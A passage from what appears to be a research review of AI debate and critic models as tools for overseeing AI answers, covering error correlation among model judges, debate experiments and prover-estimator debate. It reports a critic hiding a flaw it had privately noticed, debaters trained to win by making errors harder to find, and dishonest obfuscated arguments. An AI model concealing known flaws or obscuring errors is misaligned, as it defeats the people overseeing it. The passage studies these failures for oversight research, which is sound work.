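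Readers differ in how much of an argument they can fill in, so Nie and colleagues wrote a separate standard for each of their three test sets. For olympiad problems, leaving out a nontrivial argument is a substantial error. For research problems, an expert's sketch is acceptable if it gives a coherent route to the result and nobody has shown that the route fails. A debate would need its own standard, written with the judge in mind.

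The table shows how many invalid solutions gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. In the comparison method, the model judged each whole solution 16 times, and the share of votes against the solution determined whether it was rejected.

| Test set | Votes on whole solutions | Separate checks of each error | Separate checks, trained checker |
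|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad-style) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

More votes on whole solutions didn't close the gap. On Putnam100, 64 votes did no better than 16.

Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejection using the test solutions, which makes both methods look better than they would in practice. They therefore also chose a cut-off using 100 other valid solutions. With that cut-off, the separate checks rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no solutions. The advantage of separate checks therefore seems real, although the test sets are small. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows only one of them to be rejected.

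The experiments don't isolate the effect of the four conditions, so some of the improvement may come from searching the solution in parts or from checking each error 16 times.

The system also reviewed 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after the mistakes were corrected, so a confirmed flaw in a paper is not enough reason to reject its main result.

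There is less evidence from outside mathematics. *AndroidFlux* (2026), which looks for the first error made by models operating a phone, added a second-stage check that raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8% and left recall almost unchanged. *PRISM* (2026) examined AI-written reviews of research papers. One system invented about 16% of the flaws it reported, but all the invented flaws were minor, so a rule against reporting minor flaws would have removed them.

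### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The checker is also a language model, so it may find the critic's false alarms convincing for the same reasons the critic did. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case from a search for security holes in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten AI reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw that would have let attackers decrypt messages by watching how the software handled altered ones. Another agent then compiled and tested the software and found that the flaw didn't exist. In a different library, the reviewers unanimously dismissed a flaw that turned out to be real.

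Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

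independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and in about half of these they labelled the pair a contradiction when most people saw none. A checker from another company may well confirm a critic's false contradictions for this reason. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the models could share fewer errors on clearer cases.

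*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones, and finds that using models from different families doesn't remove the shared errors. Stronger models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

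The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%. That could mean the errors were nearly independent, depending on how often the models were wrong. If two unrelated models each got 30% of cases wrong, their errors would overlap by about 18% by chance. If each got 15% wrong, the overlap would be about 8%.

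It may still be better to use a different model as the checker. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though the researchers hid who had written them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in texts and programs written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the second model may just have been a better reviewer. These figures also measure how many errors the reviewers found, whereas a checker's main job is to reject false reports.

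A checker can be useful even if it shares errors with the model it checks. Nie and colleagues used the same model for both roles in the main version of their system, which still beat voting by a wide margin. Models seem to make different mistakes when asked about one step than when asked about a whole proof. Agreement between two models is still weak evidence, and a judge shouldn't treat it as two independent opinions.

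Where possible, the check should not depend on a model's judgement. A program can redo a sum, compare two dates or confirm that a quotation appears in the opponent's speech, and nearly all claims in a speech can be quoted. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers of hardware designs, similarly recommends settling disagreements by simulating the design instead of asking one model again. This method has limited use in debate because few claims in a speech can be simulated.

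### A revised flaw prompt

The following prompt combines these ideas. It is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it.

> You will receive the question under debate, the opponent's speeches, and a reasoning chain that summarises them. Look for these flaws:
>
> - Contradiction: claims that cannot all be true in the same sense and at the same time.
> - Unsupported assumption: a claim that the conclusion needs, that the speeches don't support, and that the judge has reason to doubt.
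> - Circular reasoning: a conclusion supported only by a restatement of itself.
> - Overgeneralisation: a claim broader than its evidence justifies.
> - Temporal mismatch: evidence from a period that may differ in a relevant way from the period of the claim, or a cause that comes after its effect.
> - Missing link: a step that could easily fail even if its premises are true.
>
> The argument may have no flaws. If you find none, answer "No flaw found."
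>
> Otherwise, report up to three flaws, the most damaging first. For each one:
>
> 1. Quote every claim involved, using the exact words from the speeches.
> 2. Explain why the step fails. You may use an imaginary case, but do not add facts.
> 3. Name the conclusion that loses support, and any support it still has.
> 4. Drop the flaw if the judge could fill the gap with something nobody here would dispute.
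> 5. Name the type of flaw, and estimate the probability that it is real.

The prompt includes the definitions because they helped so much in the comparison of three prompts. The label and the probability come last because *RTLReviewBench* found that asking for reasons before the verdict improved its reviewers more than any other change. A program would then check the quotations, and a second model, preferably different from the critic, would label each report "not real", "minor" or "substantial" without seeing the critic's probability.

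The extra fields could make the critic report flaws that aren't there. Jin and Chen found that models rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, and requiring a critic to fill in five fields may have a similar effect. The first test should therefore use sound arguments and compare the new prompt with R-Debater's original.

Suppose the question is whether a town should make its buses free, and the opponent argues:

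> "In December the town made its buses free for two weeks, and passenger numbers rose by 40%. Free buses would therefore take cars off the road all year, and the air would be cleaner."

A good critic would make two reports:

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "passenger numbers rose by 40%"; "take cars off the road" | "for two weeks"; "all year" |
| Why the step fails | The new passengers might all have walked before, which would leave the number of cars unchanged | People might take the bus to go Christmas shopping but drive for the rest of the year |
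| Effect | The claims about traffic and clean air have no other support | The argument would support free buses in December only |
| Type | Missing link | Overgeneralisation |
| Probability | 90% | 75% |

The critic shouldn't object to the step from fewer cars to cleaner air, because everyone listening knows that cars pollute, even though the speaker didn't say so. Neither report shows that free buses would fail to reduce traffic, so the judge should conclude only that this trial doesn't settle the question.

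Suppose the speaker had added, "Traffic counters recorded 10% fewer cars in those two weeks than in the two weeks before." The imaginary case in the first report would no longer fit what the speaker said, so the checker should label that report "not real". The second report would still be valid.

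## Whether flaw reports lead judges to better verdicts

An accurate flaw report doesn't help if the judge ignores it, misunderstands it or would have noticed the flaw anyway. Several experiments have therefore measured the judge's verdicts directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work on model-written critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that these critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models also invented some problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques, but also answers that were harder to criticise.

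In experiments on full debates, the results depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a passage the judge could not read, and debate led to better verdicts than consultancy. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage, so part of it had come from debaters supplying missing evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weak judges all the material for problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains. Flaw-finding is closer to the second study, because the judge already has the argument and the critic may not add evidence.

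### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything. A model answered a problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. Both then gave two rounds of speeches and could not change sides. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

The baseline was a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer. The proposer never had to argue for an answer it had not chosen, unlike the consultant in the experiments by Michael and colleagues, so the comparison is fairer to consultancy.

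The experiment used 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming tasks with hidden tests. It also used problems from ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver studies pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

The judges' scores are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Let A be the number of right answers the judge accepts, R the number of wrong answers it rejects, and E the number of verdicts it gets wrong. Then

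macro-F1 = ½ [2A / (2A + E) + 2R / (2R + E)].

Accuracy alone can overstate how well a judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones. Qwen3.5-122B solved about 74% of the programming tasks, so a judge that accepted all of its answers would be right about 74% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

For every 100 of this model's answers, the judge Qwen3.5-35B gave roughly these verdicts:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
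|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 | 70 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 9 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 18 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The judge's accuracy rose from about 80% under consultancy to 88% in debate. Almost all the improvement was on wrong answers, of which the judge accepted about 61% under consultancy and 33% in debate. Macro-F1 rose by nearly twice as much as accuracy because it weights right and wrong answers equally, even though wrong answers are the smaller group.

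In the paper, a "positive" result means agreement with the proposer, so a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the judge accepts or the critic agrees with. For a critic, a false positive is a missed flaw and a "false negative" is a false alarm.

### Where the critic helped

Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of the five pairings:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) |
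|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

Because there were only 120 grid puzzles, the true gains on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to about 25 points. The last two results are compatible with no effect, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

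Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, so Elasky and colleagues tried giving the judge two independent consultants on the programming tasks. This provided more arguments for answers but no critic. It didn't significantly help Qwen3.5-35B, and it made Qwen3-4B worse.

### How much the judge's prompt mattered

Much of the 14-point gain on code came from the judge's instructions. Under the original prompt, the judge had to treat the proposer's defence as biased and work through an example itself. It could reject a program only if it had a concrete input on which the program failed, and had to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while the debate score rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. Debate's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate. They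 did not repeat the grid puzzles with a simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too.

Their own error counts don't fit their suggestion that the sceptical wording made the judge reject right answers. The judge rejected only about 4 right answers in every 100 under consultancy, and correcting all of those would have raised macro-F1 only to about 0.73. Most of the improvement must have come from rejecting more wrong answers. The demand for a concrete failing input and the advice to lean towards "correct" may have led the judge to accept wrong answers when no critic was there to argue against them.

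A stronger judge reduced the benefit further. When Qwen3.5-122B judged debates between copies of itself, the gain was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The debate score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 across judges and prompts, while the consultancy score rose closer to it as the judge became better at assessing answers unaided.

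The simpler prompt is not always better. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

### A better critic, and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of just repeating it.

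The reported results imply roughly these macro-F1 scores:

| Debater and judge | Judge with the answer only | Critic's own verdicts | Judge after one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

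In the first three pairings, the critic was much better than the judge. In the last two it was no better, and gpt-oss-120B did worse as a critic than the smaller gpt-oss-20B did as a judge, so a judge that relied on it would have lost accuracy.

A judge can benefit from a critic only if the critic can do something the judge can't. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but that compares each model with itself, so it doesn't show that a debater can do anything the judge can't.

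Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts to find out whether the judges checked the criticism. Claude Opus recorded whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing a program or deriving a puzzle's rule. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done this work.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
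| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate did much less checking when a critic was present. They seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of looking for themselves. A person with many arguments to judge might do the same.

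These percentages are less reliable than the scores because no human checked the labels and the samples were small. But the fall from 67% to 16% is too large to be sampling error.

The evidence for the two conditions is only suggestive. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis because it rests on just five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. For example, the judge gpt-oss-20B might have gained nothing even if it had checked carefully, because its critic had so little to offer.

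In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after one critique was within 0.03 of the critic's own, so a judge that simply copied the critic would have done about as well. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check the critiques, but if they rarely reached a different verdict from the critic's, they would offer little protection against a critic that was wrong or dishonest. Researchers could test this by giving the judges persuasive critiques that argue for the wrong verdict and counting how often they agree.

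### What happened in individual debates

The paper's main example of a successful debate concerns a task called "Construct a tree". A program has to arrange n points in a tree so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The subtree at the root contains all n points, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the total can't be less than 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Given three points and a required total of 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5.

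The judge accepted the program when it saw only the answer, but in the debate it found this counterexample and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues say the critic pointed out the correct minimum, and they repeat this account in a post about the experiments. But in the transcript they printed, the critic agrees with the proposer throughout, and the judge writes that "the critique missed this bug".

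The correct minimum does appear in the critic's private reasoning, which was left in the transcript, where the judge may have seen it. There, the critic writes that the program probably fails when both numbers are 2. It then cites its instruction not to change position and plans to keep arguing that the program is correct, so the rules of the debate led it to hide the flaw.

A critic should therefore finish its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and should be free to withdraw that verdict later, including when it has reported a flaw and then finds that the argument is sound.

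In the main grid example, the critic suspected that one quarter of the proposed grid should not be a copy of the original, but dropped the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge returned to the objection, checked it against the puzzle's examples and rejected the answer. In both showcase debates, the judge reached the right verdict even though the critic had reached the wrong one. This suggests that a judge can make good use of a critic's reasoning, including objections the critic has dropped.

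The main example of failure involves gpt-oss. The critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for the input 0, although it misstated the output. The program had no special rule for 0 and printed 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having such a rule, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence. Running the program once on 0 would have shown that the output was wrong.

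Telling a judge to check for itself doesn't guarantee that it will check properly either. In another debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected it over an invented bug. The line just above the supposed bug prevented it.

### One critique is nearly enough

The later speeches rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after a full debate as after the critic's first message in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Claude models, stopping after that message cut the cost per puzzle from about $1.55 to $0.76.

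This is encouraging for the flaw-finding prompt, which produces a single report. But a reply may matter more in a debate about a speech, because the speaker may be able to supply a missing reason. The proposer of a program had little to add, because the judge could already read the program.

The proposer's replies also didn't make mistaken critics back down in the examples that Elasky and colleagues describe. One critic misread a 6 in the proposed grid as a 7, and stood by that reading after the proposer quoted the row again. A program that compared the critic's quotation with the original would have caught this. Another critic traced a correct program by hand but skipped a line that updated a running total, so it concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. It repeated the same trace when the proposer pointed out the omission.

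### Critics that agree too readily

Such false alarms were uncommon. The critics' main weakness was agreeing with wrong answers:

| Critic | Wrong answers it agreed with | Right answers it objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (grids) | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (grids) | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 37% | 16% |

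In the Reddit fallacy test described earlier, models did the opposite, catching nearly every fallacy but objecting to many sound sentences.

The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Elasky and colleagues told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution to a programming task, even one it would have written differently. They also warned it that it would lose if it objected to an answer the judge then accepted. R-Debater's prompt has no such warning and includes an instruction to find all the flaws.

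The kind of task may matter too. On a grid puzzle, an invented rule has to fit several worked examples, so it is hard to make a false objection convincing. A faulty trace of a program is easier to believe, and the critics raised more false alarms about code. But the kind of task can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Jin and Chen tested rejected at least a quarter of correct programs even when the prompt asked only for a yes or no.

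The critic was also a copy of the proposer, so it may have been prone to accept the same mistakes. In 85% to 100% of the wrong agreements that Claude Opus reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer within that framing. A critic that receives an opponent's reasoning chain could easily do the same.

Nobody has separated these causes. A simple experiment would have the same critics review the same answers under two prompts, one that allows agreement and one that demands flaws. If the false alarm rate were much higher under the second prompt, the wording would be the main cause.

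The table counts only whether the critic agreed or disagreed, so a critic that rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason still gets credit.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

For programs and grids, a real error usually means that the answer is wrong, but this isn't true of every subject. In their post about the experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say they left out mathematics problems marked only on the final answer because models in pilot debates often reached the right number through illogical steps. They suspected that the models had memorised the answers, but the same thing happened with olympiad problems from the previous few months.

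Under these conditions, a better critic could make the judge less accurate by correctly reporting bad steps in solutions that reached the right answer. Elasky and colleagues plan to use mathematics problems with a marking scheme for individual steps, so that a real flaw would count against a solution even if its final answer was right.

A faulty answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of the wrong programs after a debate and 30% without one. The researchers traced this to tasks whose descriptions didn't match their tests, so a program could do what the description required and still fail. An automated check of all 1,140 tasks found at least one problem in 57% of them. The team excluded BigCodeBench from the main results.

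### Human judges

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as bioprinting and exoplanets. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had to defend an assigned statement, so neither was free to agree with the other. They argued over three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for one statement while the judge asked questions.

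The participants were English speakers recruited online, and each read one debate or took part in one consultancy. They chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
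| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The improvement in accuracy after debate was statistically significant. Debate and consultancy each corrected about a fifth of the participants, but consultancy misled about as many as it corrected, while debate misled very few. Consultancy also raised confidence the most without improving accuracy, which is a serious problem for any system that relies on a judge's confidence.

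The comparison between the two formats is less certain than it looks in the table. The final scores differ by only 9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Debate didn't fully overcome mistaken beliefs. Among people who began with the wrong general belief, the share who chose the true statement rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing.

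People who were more confident after a debate were more often correct. In a larger group that included people who went on to discuss the debate with others, 61% chose correctly. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or above, 75% were correct. Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident answers, and these groups were right 65% of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

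Most of this evidence comes from debates in which debaters could introduce new facts, which R-Debater's critic may not do. In a debate about 1970s American policy on supersonic airliners, the debater defending the false statement argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The reasoning is mostly sound, but the premise is false. The other debater replied that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Under R-Debater's ban on new evidence, the critic could only have called the premise unsupported. People might gain much less from a critic limited to logical flaws, and Carro and colleagues did not test one.

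### Model judges

The same debates had mixed effects on models:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after debate, but it also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

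The order of the arguments explains much of the decline among the small models. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference in the tests that compared the two orders. Running a small judge model on both orders helps identify unreliable verdicts, since those that change depend on the order.

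Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, so that they would start out wrong as often as people did. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but did not significantly change the accuracy of three other large models. GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

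People gained more from debate than most models did, but they were less accurate. All the large models finished above 78% when they had no assigned belief, compared with 57.6% for people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned many of the facts, so the debaters could add little. This fits the finding that Qwen3.5-122B gained very little from a critic that was a copy of itself.

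However, the judges in the two studies had different tasks. A judge can test an objection to a program by tracing the code, but can only compare debaters' claims about supersonic airliners with what it already knows. People did well on the airliner task, but Elasky and colleagues used no human judges, so their results don't show whether people would check an objection or take the critic's word for it.

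Elasky and colleagues recommend trying a critic on a small sample with known answers before using it on new material. The critic's verdicts should be more accurate than the judge's unaided ones, and the transcripts should show the judge testing the critic's claims. Contested speeches have no answer key, so the flaw-finding prompt would have to be tried on questions that do. The trial should include bad arguments for true conclusions and good arguments with a false premise, because a list of logical flaws is most likely to mislead the judge in those cases.

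## Debaters that are rewarded for winning

Most of the critics described so far only followed a prompt. In the 2018 debate proposal, the debaters also learn from the judge's verdicts, so they do more of whatever wins. A critic trained this way will learn to report flaws that the judge accepts, whether or not they are real. A proposer may learn to reason better, or to make its errors harder to find.

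Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in accuracy, in debates where each side defended an assigned answer to a reading comprehension question.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, if a model makes a claim that exploits an ambiguous word, its opponent can question a copy of the model saved when it made the claim. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so a debater that changes the word's meaning to suit the moment is likely to contradict itself.

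They found no remedy for a long argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate. This "obfuscated arguments problem" arises when six things are true:

1. The conclusion is false, and both debaters know it.
2. The argument fails because of one or a few bad steps among many.
3. There are too many steps to check them all, and spot checks will probably miss the bad ones.
4. Neither debater knows which steps are bad, so the honest critic can only give each step a small chance of being wrong.
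5. Some honest arguments for true conclusions are just as long and just as fragile. A dishonest critic can claim that they contain a flaw somewhere, and that it doesn't know where.
6. The honest debater can't convince the judge that a critic should be able to find a flaw if there is one.

The judge then hears much the same exchange whether the conclusion is true or false.

A critic can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. Suppose a proposer argues that the number is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the critic can't tell which. If it always could tell, it could narrow the range repeatedly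 until it found a factor. Bob could win the 2018 debate about counting primes only because he knew the right count for each half of the range.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA argument would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factoring a number is far harder than testing whether it is prime, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked like honest ones. As far as the researchers could tell, every physics question they studied allowed an obfuscated argument, although they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

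The sixth premise is the easiest to dispute, because an experienced physicist may notice that an argument is strangely roundabout. But that suspicion comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't.

### A hundred steps, each 99% likely to be right

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

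0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The argument therefore probably contains an error, even though a judge would be right to accept any single step. The 37% depends on how the errors are related:

| Relation between the errors | Chance that a given step is wrong | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is wrong, and nobody knows which | 1% | 0% |
| The errors are independent | 1% | 37% |
| Either all the steps are wrong or none is | 1% | 99% |

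An obfuscated argument can be like the top row. The critic knows that the argument fails, but can't convey this by giving an honest probability for each step separately.

Spot checks don't help much when one bad step is enough to make an argument fail. If one step in a 100-step argument is bad, checking ten steps at random will find it only 10% of the time. A judge who began with even odds that the argument was sound should be only about 53% confident after ten clean checks. But if the conclusion could fail only when at least 20 steps were wrong, ten random checks would find an error in a bad argument about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

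The numbers in this example are fairly realistic. When the researchers wrote out honest physics arguments, less than half of each argument already contained about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

A flaw-finding critic would have nothing to report about an obfuscated argument, because it can't quote the faulty step or offer a witness. Under the revised prompt proposed earlier, it would have to answer "No flaw found", which the judge could mistake for approval. The prompt should also have the critic estimate how likely the conclusion is to be true, whether or not it has found a flaw.

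### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. The proposer becomes a "prover" and the critic an "estimator", whose only task is to give probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
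2. The prover states whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 are repeated for it. This continues until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the prover's reward is

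rᵏ · a · (v − p),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and a is −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether the prover called p too high, about right or too low. The value v is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. To find v, the rules draw true or false for each subclaim at random, using the estimator's own probabilities, and check whether the claim follows. In the last round, v is the human verdict. The round number k counts down to 0 and r is less than 1, so later rounds are worth more. An estimator that gives false probabilities has to face the human verdict eventually, and an honest prover can then win back its earlier losses.

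Take the argument with exactly one bad step in 100. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true, and also states that exactly one is false, so it can give the whole argument a probability of 0. Suppose the prover picks a step for a person to judge and calls 99% too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, for an average of

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

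Calling 99% too high also earns nothing on average. The prover can't profit from an error it can't locate, so the estimator doesn't need to locate it either. (A real debate would have to split the 100 steps into small groups over several rounds, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 8 for every subclaim in a group.)

However, an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its steps. Honest provers therefore need "stable" arguments. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

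Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is then 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study can overturn the claim at most 4% of the time. For a chain that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, so with a 1% chance of error in each step, the conclusion could fail every time. Halving the chain repeatedly doesn't solve this, because each split has a ρ of 2 and seven rounds of splitting multiply to 128.

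If the prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, it can win by being honest. If it is dishonest, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can stop it from gaining an advantage, even if the argument is obfuscated. But an honest prover whose only argument is unstable will lose. The protocol therefore rejects both the honest and the dishonest arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, rather than distinguishing between them. This protects the judge from false conclusions but also excludes some true ones.

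"Somewhat more" computing power can be a lot. With a ρ of 4 and a depth d of 5, the reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. The estimator is useful only if its errors are smaller than this. The proven bound on its computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which here is a factor of nearly 17 million, though a practical estimator may need much less computation. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that didn't support the proof, and the current version corrects this.

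The first attempt to train such debaters didn't get far enough to test the idea. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, but models this small may be unable to break down an argument. The experiment also did not test obfuscation.

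### What debate training improved

Kenton and colleagues had more success with an ordinary critic in the mathematics debates described earlier. They trained one model to play both proposer and critic. They did not train the weaker judge, which voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of those votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

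| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

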